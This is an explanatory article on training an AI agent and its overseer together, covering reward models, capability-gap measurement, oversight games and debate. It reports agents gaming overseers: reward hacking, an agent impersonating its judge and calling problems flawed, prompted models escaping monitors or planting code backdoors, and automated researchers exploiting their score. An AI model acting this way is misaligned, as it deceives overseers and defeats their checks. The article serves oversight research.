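# Training an AI Agent and Its Overseer Together to Keep Their Capability Gap Small

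## How one learned system supervises another

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task, which can range from writing an answer or a proof to operating a computer for hours. Developers often supervise the agent with a second model, the overseer, which judges its work. In simultaneous training, they update both models in the same run, either at every step or in alternating rounds. They do this to keep the capability gap small, so that the agent does not become so much more capable than the overseer that the overseer's judgments are no longer useful. A simpler method is to use a frozen overseer, which stays fixed while the agent trains against it.

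### Weights, pretraining and learning from a score

A language model is a very large arithmetic function. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The numbers it multiplies by are the model's weights. A large model has many billions of weights, and a training program sets them automatically. The program makes a prediction with the current weights, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this process many times.

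The first stage is pretraining, in which the program adjusts the model's weights to better predict each next token in a very large body of text. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of knowledge but doesn't apply it consistently. Given the statement of a theorem, it may continue with a proof or with a student's complaint about the homework, since both occur in its training text.

Reinforcement learning comes next, and it uses a score instead of a text to imitate. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, describes a common form. The program draws a question and has the model write several candidate answers. A verifier gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make the answers that scored 1 more likely and the others less likely, and draws the next question.

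*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used training algorithm, sets the size of each adjustment to the agent. The algorithm scores a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's mean from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the agent writes eight answers, and the two correct ones score 1 while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the adjustment is about +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight get the same score, every adjustment is zero and the agent learns nothing from that question. The agent therefore learns only from differences in the scores, including those caused by the scorer's mistakes.

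### Why people cannot do all the scoring

Some tasks are easy to score. A short program can determine who won a game of Go, and an answer key is enough to check an arithmetic problem. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point out that most useful tasks lack such a check, so people have to supply the training signal, and that for some tasks people cannot supply it either. Their examples are economic policy, frontier science and the security of a large computer network. They call such tasks "beyond human scale" because one person can neither do them nor take in enough to judge someone else's attempt. The results may eventually show up in, say, several years of growth figures, but a signal that late is poorly suited to training.

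Cost limits human supervision well before that point. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots, where reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to review in full. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and a reward model, a network that assigns a number to a piece of behaviour, scored the rest. Even so, 5,000 human judgments for one Atari game took about five hours and would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. The team estimated that the reward model had cut the need for human feedback roughly a thousandfold.

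The reward model has to get its numbers from somewhere. People compare more consistently than they grade, so the raters watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. Training then fitted the reward model to predict those picks by this rule, where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips:

P(a person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If two clips have equal rewards, a person should prefer each one half the time. If one clip's reward is higher by 1, a person should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the expected result of a game. The same method works for language models, with pairs of written answers in place of clips.

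A reward model lets a limited amount of human judgment cover more cases, but it doesn't improve that judgment, and it reproduces its faults. *AI Alignment*, a survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), lists several: annotators from different backgrounds bring different biases, some may skew their labels on purpose, and all of them struggle with complex tasks. Labelling also gets slower as agents improve. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write mathematical proofs, marking proofs by hand took longer as the problems got harder and the errors subtler.

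*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's research plan. It gives the example of a person grading a move by AlphaGo, the company's Go program. The move may look odd but be excellent, and the person has no good way to tell. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the capability gap widens, particularly when the system works at machine speed and scale, so they plan to use AI for part of the oversight. Researchers call this scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot evaluate well unaided. Shah and colleagues' goal, which no existing reward model comes near, is a signal as good as one from a person who understood every reason behind the system's output and could reflect on it without limit.

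### Scoring in training, watching in use

An overseer can supervise an agent at either of two stages. During training, it produces the score. A reward model scores qualities such as helpfulness that have no precise definition, while a verifier checks whether work is correct. The verifier of Shao and colleagues reads a proof, lists the problems it finds, and gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. That score is the reward for the model that wrote the proof. An answer key could not replace the verifier, because many theorems have no final answer to look up and a model can reach a right answer by wrong reasoning.

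After training, the overseer monitors what the agent does in use and can block an action or pass it to someone for review. Shah and colleagues treat training as the first line of defence and monitoring as part of the second, in case training fails and the agent pursues goals its developers never intended. They compare such an agent to what computer security calls an untrusted insider, an employee with real access whom the company does not fully trust. Since a capable monitor is expensive to run on everything, they propose that a cheap monitor read all of the agent's output and pass only the suspicious or unclear cases to a stronger one.

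If a monitor misses a harmful action, the action goes through, but if a scorer misses one, the agent is rewarded for it and the update makes the agent more likely to do it again. Shah and colleagues advise caution about combining the two jobs by training the agent on the monitor's alarms, because the agent may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of dropping it. If the alarms then stopped, the developer wouldn't know which had happened.

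### Reward hacking

An agent is reward hacking when it scores well with its overseer without doing what the designers meant the score to measure. This happens because the score is a proxy that is easier to compute than the real goal, and Ji and colleagues note that proxies often leave out part of that goal.

Suppose a company trains an agent to summarise medical studies. The overseer is a reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons by raters who read the summaries but seldom the studies. In those comparisons, the better summaries also tended to sound more confident, because the early agent hedged most when it was confused about the study. The reward model therefore learned to give some credit for confidence itself. During reinforcement learning, the agent writes eight summaries of one study, and two of them state that a drug reduces pain when the study found only that it may. Those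 two score a little above the mean, so the update makes that phrasing more likely. After thousands of updates, the agent reports every tentative finding as settled. The scores rise throughout training, while accuracy rises at first and then falls, so the decline can't be detected from the scores alone.

An agent can learn to exploit a flawed score without intending to fool anyone, because training favors whatever raises the score, whether through real improvement or an error in the scoring. Christiano and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Ji and colleagues cite research in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more. In reward tampering, a cruder form of the problem, the agent interferes with the process that produces the score.

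The company in the example can show raters the overconfident summaries next to the studies, collect new comparisons, and retrain the reward model on them. The retrained model stops rewarding false confidence, but reinforcement learning then pushes the agent toward whatever that model still gets wrong, so the company will have to repeat the process.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers have updated the overseer during training since the first modern reward models. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people kept comparing clips of the agent's behaviour as it learned, and the reward model kept training on their comparisons. When the researchers instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. Because the labels come from people, this method stops working when people can no longer tell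 good behaviour from bad.

Between 2016 and 2018, Paul Christiano, that paper's first author, worked on a way past this limit by building the overseer out of the agent itself. In the version he published with Shlegeris and Amodei, a person works with several copies of the current agent. This group should be "modestly smarter" than one copy alone, and it supplies the signal from which the agent learns. Making a stronger overseer from a model by using more copies of it, or giving it more time or tools, is called amplification. The group improves as the agent improves.

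The proposal to train an agent and its overseer in step, as opponents, dates from 2022. One example is Bricman's oversight league, in which the agent and its evaluator improve by trying to outdo each other. It appears in *Hypothesis Subspace*, a collection of ideas from Refine, a research programme hosted by the AI safety company Conjecture. The proposal included no experiments.

Most of the experiments in 2025 and 2026 came from teams with a different aim, improving models at mathematics and code. In November 2025 Shao and colleagues reported training their proof verifier and proof writer in alternating rounds, because a stronger writer produces proofs whose flaws the verifier may miss on a single reading. Three papers in the first half of 2026 went further and trained one model for both roles. *V1* (2026) trained a model to check its solutions as it produced them during training. *Soft-SVeRL*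 (2026) added labelled examples to keep the model's judgments of correctness from drifting toward whatever it tended to write. Li and colleagues used no labels and trained the checking role partly on questions where most of the model's answers agreed.

Work in mathematics and code is good evidence on whether the method works, because someone can usually check the overseer's judgments afterwards. The safety case for simultaneous training is about tasks where nobody can, and the evidence applies less surely to those. Even on checkable tasks, early results are mixed and leave open whether an overseer must learn alongside its agent and whether that is enough. *V1* reports that a model that learned to check its current solutions did better on every benchmark in the comparison than one that learned from solutions collected before training. But *Soft-SVeRL* reports that training the verifier alongside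 the agent does not by itself stop the scores from inflating.

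## What the capability gap is and how it is measured

Developers need to measure the capability gap to keep it small. The gap is how much more able the agent is than its overseer, either in general or at the task being overseen, and these two comparisons can have opposite results. People also use "gap" for differences in what the two models can see, and for the difference between producing an answer and judging one. The distinction matters because updating an overseer's weights may make it more skilful but cannot give it access to a document it never receives.

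### Four differences that can come apart

A gap in general ability is a difference in performance across many kinds of task. Researchers usually measure it with a public ranking. For example, *Interactive Monitoring* (2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, but warns that the index does not directly measure skill at monitoring.

Such a gap can be enormous and make no difference. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, simulated an assistant that serves several customers and sometimes leaks one customer's data to another. In the easiest version, the leaked value is plainly the wrong kind, such as a blood type where a delivery address should be. A 20-line program that can only check each value against a list for that field catches every such leak with no false alarms.

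Nine language models averaged 60.9% on the same task, where guessing would score 50%. They have far more general ability than the program, so they lacked skill at this particular oversight task. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was of the right kind for the field raised the average of seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. Xu found no relation between a model's general ability and how far it fell short. But nine models are enough to detect only a strong relation, and all of them, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind current systems.

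Newer models show a similar mismatch. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) had small models do back-office work for an imaginary online shop, such as issuing refunds and handling product recalls. An overseer saw each irreversible action before it took effect and could replace one action per run, without knowing whether the run would otherwise fail. The researchers compared the agent's success rate when it continued from the replacement with its rate when they replayed the original action. On 62 runs heading for failure, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with downloadable weights, raised the success rate by 43.5 points as overseer, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol raised it by only 30.6.

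Yet GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing the same runs afterwards. When it could read the whole record and knew that the agent had failed, its corrections added 45.2 points. Part of its weakness as a live overseer may come from doing too little work at each check, since DeepSeek's model wrote more than eight times as much. DeepSeek's model had also produced some of the failing runs. On those runs the overseer and the agent were the same model, so there was no gap in general ability, but the overseer could still help where the agent had gone wrong.

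An information gap is the information an agent has that its overseer lacks. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) give an example in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. A user wanted to know how much people typically pay to build a second storey onto their home. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they were not enough to answer the question. A judge shown only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge was also shown the passages, it pointed to the one that gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

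On a larger set of claims, Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad items a judge flags and the share of good items it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. A better judge did not make up for the missing source, since the best judge without the source scored 0.587 and the worst judge with it scored 0.775.

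Xu gives the exact limit on what any overseer can do with a single record of the agent's behaviour:

best balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

Here TV is the total variation distance between the records that a well-behaved system produces and the records that a misbehaving one produces. It is 0 if the two sets of records look exactly alike and 1 if no record could come from both. If the assistant gives out another customer's address, and that address is as plausible as the right one, TV is 0 and no overseer can beat 50%, however capable it is. The nine models scored at chance in this case, and still scored only 50.4% when asked to imagine how the conversation would have gone with different data. They reached 90.0% when Xu ran the request a second time with the other customer's data changed and gave them a rule for comparing the two answers.

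The generation-verification gap is how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing them. Unlike the other gaps, it is a property of a single model, and a large gap helps the overseer. Suppose two copies of a model are given the same very large number. One has to find its two prime factors, which may take an infeasible amount of searching, while the other only has to multiply the proposed factors to check them. Both copies have the same ability and information, but the second has a far easier task. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the gap to the time that searching takes, arguing that any judge with enough time could also produce answers by proposing candidates and testing each one.

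This advantage varies. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to tell true statements from false ones before they could answer the corresponding questions. The gap then narrowed as both skills approached their ceiling, and it closed in most of the models. If the same holds for other kinds of knowledge, a model judging its own copy has the largest advantage on material it has only partly learned. The advantage can also reverse. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites an experiment in which models were better at writing checks for software than at telling which checks were correct.

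### A rating for the overseer and a rating for the agent

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put a number on the gap at the oversight task itself. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", which is the overseer, and a "Houdini", the agent that tries to get past it. Each model plays both roles against the others. The researchers record how often each overseer beats each agent, and then look for the Elo ratings that best predict those results. Every model gets two ratings, one as an overseer and one as an agent. The overseer's chance of winning is:

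p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_agent − E_overseer)/400))

If the two ratings are equal, the exponent is 0 and the overseer wins half the time. If the overseer is 100 points behind, the exponent is 0.25 and 10^0.25 is about 1.78, so p is 1/2.78, or 36%. At 200 points behind, p is 24%. At 400 points behind, the exponent is 1, so p is 1/11, or about 9%.

When this kind of gap is zero, the overseer therefore has only even odds of winning. It would need a lead of about 800 points to win 99 games in 100. A model that supervises a copy of itself may not have even odds, because its rating as an overseer can be well above or below its rating as an agent. Only the differences between ratings affect the predictions, so adding 500 points to every rating in a game would change none of them.

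### From general ability to skill at a game

A developer usually knows an agent's general ability before knowing how well it can evade a particular overseer. Engels and colleagues therefore ask how a model's rating in a game depends on its general ability, g. They measure g by the model's rating in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They propose a line with two bends, at g₁ and g₂:

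- rating = low, if g is at most g₁
- rating = low + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
- rating = high, if g is at least g₂

Below g₁ the model is too weak to play the game properly, and a little more general ability doesn't change its rating. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points to the rating. Above g₂ the model already plays as well as the game allows, like a perfect player of noughts and crosses. The researchers call this curve a double ReLU, after a function used in neural networks that stays flat and then rises in a straight line.

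The slope α determines how much a gap in general ability matters in a game. Suppose for simplicity that both roles have the same curve and the agent is 200 points ahead in general ability. If α is 0.5, the agent is 100 points ahead in the game and the overseer wins 36% of the time. If α is 2, the agent is 400 points ahead and the overseer wins 9% of the time. If both models are past g₂, the agent has no lead in the game.

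In practice the two roles have different curves, so keeping the models level in general ability can leave them unequal in the game. Suppose an agent and an overseer start with the same general ability and the same rating in the game, and training adds 200 points of general ability to each. If the slope is 0.5 for the overseer and 1.5 for the agent, the overseer gains 100 points in the game and the agent gains 300. A leaderboard of general ability would still show no gap, but the overseer's chance of winning would drop from 50% to 24%.

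Engels and colleagues first tested the curve on a toy game in which two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who brings the count to 1, 6, 11 and then 16 can always reach 21. The researchers asked models to write programs that play the game and set the programs against each other. The ratings were flat for the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once the models had found the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models did not fit the curve well. The researchers suspect this is because of Chatbot Arena, whose voters may reward a pleasing manner as well as intelligence.

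*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers some independent support. In the study, 15 models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged each other's solutions without the answer key. On problems of medium difficulty, judging skill rose steadily with solving skill. On easy problems the two were barely related, and on hard ones the relationship had a threshold. These results would fit a curve with two bends, with most overseers past the upper bend on easy problems and many near the lower bend on hard ones. The study also found that overseers missed a larger share of strong agents' errors than of weak agents' errors, so an overseer that stays the same catches a smaller share of its agent's errors as the agent improves.

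### Four oversight games

In their main experiments, Engels and colleagues used four games that stand in for real oversight. They fitted each set of ratings with either a straight line or a line with a plateau at one or both ends, and penalised the more complicated versions to avoid mistaking noise for a bend.

Debate gave the most encouraging result. Two agents, the debaters, argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds. The overseer, acting as judge, reads the transcript without seeing the text that the question is based on, then picks a winner. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not. The researchers had expected this because a persuasive case for the wrong answer meets an opposing case for the right one. Two other question sets gave similar results, but on the fourth, greater capability helped neither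 side much.

These debaters followed a prompt and had no training in persuading the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a later Google DeepMind paper by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, reports that agents trained with reinforcement learning come to fool the model that judges them, and that adding a debate opponent reduces this.

In the party game Mafia, one player secretly belongs to the mafia and the other five are villagers, who act as overseers. The mafia player removes one villager each night, and each day the remaining players discuss and vote on whom to expel. Performance in both roles improved roughly linearly with general ability, but the villagers improved faster, so greater ability helped detection more than deception.

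Wargames is a role-play about a fictional company close to building a very capable AI. One model plays the AI, prompted to gain trust and escape, and another plays the monitor that has to contain it. Each submits five actions for every simulated month, and a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates the consequences. After five months the narrator decides whether the AI escaped. Models with greater general ability did better as the monitor, but mostly not as the escaping AI. This apparent advantage for oversight may be more a product of the game. The researchers changed the rules to try to make greater ability help the escaping AI, with little effect, and they found that strong and weak models used much the same strategies.

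In Backdoor Code, by contrast, overseers had the advantage among the models tested. The agent alters a working program so that it gives a wrong output for one input of the agent's choosing. To win, it has to pass the program's original tests, which it cannot see, and get past an overseer that inspects the code. Even the strongest agents beat the weakest overseers barely half the time. But the agents' ratings rose faster with general ability than the overseers' did, so the overseers' advantage would eventually disappear if both trends continued. The agents' ratings rose because stronger agents more often produced a backdoor that worked, though their working backdoors were no better at escaping notice. That source of improvement will run out once nearly every attempt works.

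Engels and colleagues conclude from the four games that developers should choose forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with the higher rating, and in which general ability raises the overseer's rating quickly and the agent's only slowly. Where both conditions hold, the overseer's lead grows as the two models improve together. Where general ability raises the agent's rating faster, as in Backdoor Code, the overseer's general ability has to improve faster than the agent's for the overseer to keep its lead.

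The slopes are weak evidence about current systems. The researchers ran most of the games between February and April 2025 on 14 models, the strongest of which was a version of GPT-4o. The models' Chatbot Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so any estimate for a gap wider than 274 points, including the paper's own success rates at 400 points, extends the fitted lines beyond the data. The agents were also deceptive only because the researchers prompted them to be, and an agent that had learned through training to get past its overseer might improve along a different line. The method remains more useful than the numbers because anyone can repeat the games with newer models.

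### Does ability lie on one scale?

Elo ratings assume that a single number per role can predict every result. Bricman's oversight league similarly assumes that an agent whose capability keeps growing faster than its overseer's will eventually be able to fool the overseer. A commenter on the proposal described a case in which capabilities cannot be ordered this way.

Ratings cannot describe every group of agents and overseers. For example, an agent A might be able to fool a strong overseer S but not a very weak overseer W, because W rejects anything offered by an agent with A's source code. Nearly every other agent can fool W. Since W beats A and A beats S, W's rating must be higher than A's, and A's must be higher than S's. W should then do better than S against every agent, but it does worse against nearly all of them. Bricman accepted that the assumption that ratings can describe the players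 was the most fragile one in the proposal.

Training could unintentionally produce something like W. An overseer that has only ever trained against one agent may learn that agent's habits, such as a phrase that tends to come before its mistakes. It would then do well against that agent but poorly against a new one. Games between two models that trained together could therefore overstate the overseer's skill.

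Uneven skills are a more ordinary problem. An overseer may be better than its agent at spotting arithmetic errors but worse at spotting security flaws, so it makes little sense to ask which is more capable. Xu found that skill at oversight can itself be uneven. Given a second run to compare and a rule for comparing it, GPT-4o-mini scored in the high nineties at detecting leaked data, but with the same kind of help it scored 50%, no better than guessing, at detecting whether a model was just agreeing with the user.

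An average across areas can hide a weakness like this one. Suppose an overseer is rated 200 points above its agent in four areas and 200 points below it in a fifth. Its average lead is 120 points, which corresponds to winning about two games in three. But it wins only 24% of the time in the fifth area, so the uncaught errors that training reinforces will tend to be concentrated there. To know whether the overseer is keeping up, a developer has to measure the gap in each area separately and pay most attention to the area where the overseer does worst.

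## The argument for training both together, and whether matched ability is needed

Measuring the capability gap is worth the trouble only if a wide gap makes oversight fail. The case for simultaneous training assumes that it does, and it has four premises:

1. An overseer can penalise only what it can recognise as bad, so it needs ability comparable to the agent's.
2. Training an agent against a fixed overseer searches out the overseer's errors.
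3. The agent grows more able as it trains.
4. Training the overseer alongside the agent keeps the two level.

The conclusion is that developers must train the two together.

This conclusion does not follow, even if all four premises are true. The first three imply that an overseer which starts level with its agent and never changes will eventually fail. A developer could avoid that by choosing an overseer far more capable than the agent will ever become, as when a company uses its largest model to train a small one. It could also end the run before the agent pulls ahead, replace the overseer between runs, or amplify the same overseer by giving it more time or tools. Premise 4 adds only that simultaneous training would work too. To show that simultaneous training is necessary, the argument needs a further premise that the alternatives are unavailable or worse. That premise is most plausible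 for a developer's most capable model, because the developer has nothing better to supervise it with.

Premise 4 is also an empirical claim that does not follow from the other three. Training could improve both models and still leave the overseer further behind. In the *Soft-SVeRL* experiments, scores could inflate even while the verifier was learning too.

Premise 2 does not depend on premise 1. An overseer can be more capable than its agent and still make mistakes, and reinforcement learning will reward the agent whenever it happens to exploit one. So even if matched ability is unnecessary, it could still be useful to keep updating the overseer to correct its mistakes before the agent learns to rely on them.

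### What the first premise assumes

The first half of premise 1 is nearly true by definition. An overseer that rejected everything would penalise bad work without recognising it, but it would penalise good work equally and teach the agent nothing. The second half, that recognising bad work takes comparable ability, is an empirical claim, and most of the disagreement is about it.

The clearest statement in its favour comes from Shah and colleagues, who write that supervision becomes more difficult "as the capability gap widens". They infer this from one of their background assumptions, that nothing fundamental limits AI to human-level ability, rather than from an experiment. One of their examples is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which they credit with an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any person's.

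The statement is about degree, so supervision could get steadily harder and still be possible across a wide gap if the overseer had some other advantage. Shah and colleagues' plan relies on such advantages. It also relies on general capabilities improving without large sudden jumps, so that researchers can test each method on one generation of systems before they need it for the next. There are four main candidates for the overseer's advantage.

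### Checking can be easier than producing

Someone who could never have written a proof may still be able to follow it, so an overseer might be able to judge an agent that is well ahead of it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared how well models solve and judge programming-contest problems and the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the problems and judged 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. A judge that approved every solution would be right about as often as the solver, so the difference reflects skill at checking.

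People still have this advantage over some AI systems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a team of AI agents that did alignment research at Anthropic. The human researchers spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with them. But they expect that if developers optimise such agents only for results, the agents will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

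A model that is better at judging solutions than at producing them has an advantage when it oversees a copy of itself, but a large enough capability gap will eliminate that advantage. When the agent is much stronger, the overseer has to notice errors that it would not have known to avoid. Zhou and colleagues found that overseers miss a larger share of a strong agent's errors than of a weak agent's.

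Checking an answer can also require producing one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained an agent on mathematics problems, with a judge that had to decide whether the agent's final answer was correct. If the judge finds a flaw in the agent's reasoning, the final answer may still be right, so the judge has to solve the problem itself to find out.

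Their experiment is a good test of whether matched ability and an easier job are enough. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model that solved 66.7% of the held-out problems when the researchers gave it the agent's job. The agent, a version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that. With the judge's verdicts as its only reward for correctness, the agent's accuracy rose to 72.6%, clearly above the judge's, and then fell while its reward kept rising.

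By then the agent had found ways to persuade the judge without solving the problem. It declared problems flawed, used authoritative language, and inserted comments that impersonated the judge. The impersonation appeared in about 90% of cases when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all cases by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Its verdicts had been good enough to train the agent to surpass it, which counts against premise 1, but they became unreliable as training continued, as premise 2 predicts.

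### What a strong model can learn from a weak teacher

Premise 1 also suggests that an agent cannot learn to do a task better than its overseer can judge it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, with a small model as the teacher and a much larger one as the student. They reasoned that the student has probably already learned the relevant concept in pretraining. If it can write complicated code, it should also have some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. The teacher then only has to bring that knowledge out, and labels with some mistakes might be enough.

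The experiment has three steps. The researchers train the small model on correct labels, and it becomes the teacher. The teacher labels new examples, mistakes included, and the student trains on those labels. Finally, the researchers train another copy of the large model on correct labels to see the best it can do, which they call the ceiling. They measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

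PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%. A student that scores 75% has recovered 15 of the 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. If it had copied the teacher and scored 60%, the PGR would be 0. A student that scored 84% would have a PGR of 0.8.

In nearly every setting the student did better than its teacher, which the researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. On 22 sets of language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2. The researchers then added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly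 0.8.

Results on the other two tasks were worse. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers, and for a given teacher it fell as the student got larger, though crossing the gap in several smaller steps helped. On the third task, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap and almost never more than a fifth. This result is the most relevant to oversight because predicting these preferences is the job of a reward model, which acts as an overseer, and the method did worst at it.

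The students also learned some of their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between them was large, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on the reward-modelling task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct labels. Larger students, however, repeated fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones.

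Burns and colleagues give two reasons their set-up may be too easy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than the student models copied a small model's mistakes. The student models had also been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks, while nobody has written down how to do tasks beyond human ability.

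A third difference, which matters more for simultaneous training, is that the students in these experiments learned from a fixed set of labelled examples, not by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the agent produces the examples itself and is rewarded for those the overseer wrongly approves, so the overseer's mistakes become more common in the data as training goes on. The weak-to-strong experiments are evidence that an agent can make good use of a weak overseer's labels, but they did not test whether the overseer can still judge accurately when an agent trains against it.

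### Automated research on the same problem

The agents that Wen and colleagues describe were working on this measure. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models from Alibaba, and their task was to predict which of two chat replies is better. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a combined 800 hours, and shared their findings on a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

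Several of their methods used information already in the student to correct for the teacher's errors. One of them, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal activity, without labels, for a pattern that separates right answers from wrong ones. It then gave more weight to the training examples where the answer from this pattern matched the teacher's label. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how reliable the teacher's label was on each example and relied more on the student's prediction where the label seemed unreliable.

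The best method also worked on two other tasks, scoring a PGR of 0.94 at checking mathematics and 0.47 at checking code. The second method Anthropic tried scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code, where the student's untrained judgments were much weaker. When researchers applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, performance improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

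The nine researchers reached the figure of 0.97 with indirect help from correct labels. The student trained without these labels, but the researchers could submit predictions as often as they liked and chose among methods using the resulting PGR, which is computed from the labels. A developer with a task that nobody can check would have no such score, and would have to hope that a method chosen on checkable tasks also works on that one. The results on mathematics and code suggest that methods sometimes carry over in this way.

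The automated researchers also exploited the score. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. Some ran the code they were supposed to be judging. Others changed one answer at a time and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct labels for the examples they were least sure of. The people running the project had predicted none of these tricks, but they caught and disqualified the entries.

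Methods that correct the teacher with the student's own judgment have a more basic limit. As they depend less on the teacher, they depend more on the student's knowledge being both correct and accessible. That is a reasonable assumption for a model that has only been pretrained, like the student here, but less reasonable for an agent that has already learned to mislead an overseer, which is the case that most worries people who want better oversight.

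### Debate as help for a weak judge

If a judge cannot find the flaws in an answer, another capable model can point them out, which is the idea behind debate.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program checked the quotations. AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% when they answered without help, and human judges improved from 60% to 88%. Judges improved less when a single adviser argued for one answer, with AI judges right 54% of the time and human judges 78%. Selecting more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate when they heard only one adviser.

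This was an information gap, however, because the debaters had the story and the judge did not. Verified quotations are a good way to close that kind of gap. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on nine tasks, including some in mathematics, logic and science where the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was less capable. Debate still beat a single adviser on all nine. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the judge lacked the text, and the benefit was small or absent when the judge was just less capable.

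Newer work suggests when debate does help with a gap in ability. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model wrote a solution, a second copy of it acted as critic and said whether it agreed, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. One of these judges, Gemini 3 Flash, gained 14 points even though it could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while the model it was judging solved 62.5%. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that an overseer needs ability comparable to the agent's.

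In the other two pairs the judge gained nothing, because the critics were no better than their judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also became less careful. When one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases. With a critic, the figure fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. All five of the stronger models were considerably better at checking than at solving, so the generation-verification gap did not predict where debate would work. The difference in checking skill between critic and judge did predict it, although five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

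In the three successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's. The judge relied on the critic's ability to check solutions. A single critique was enough, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

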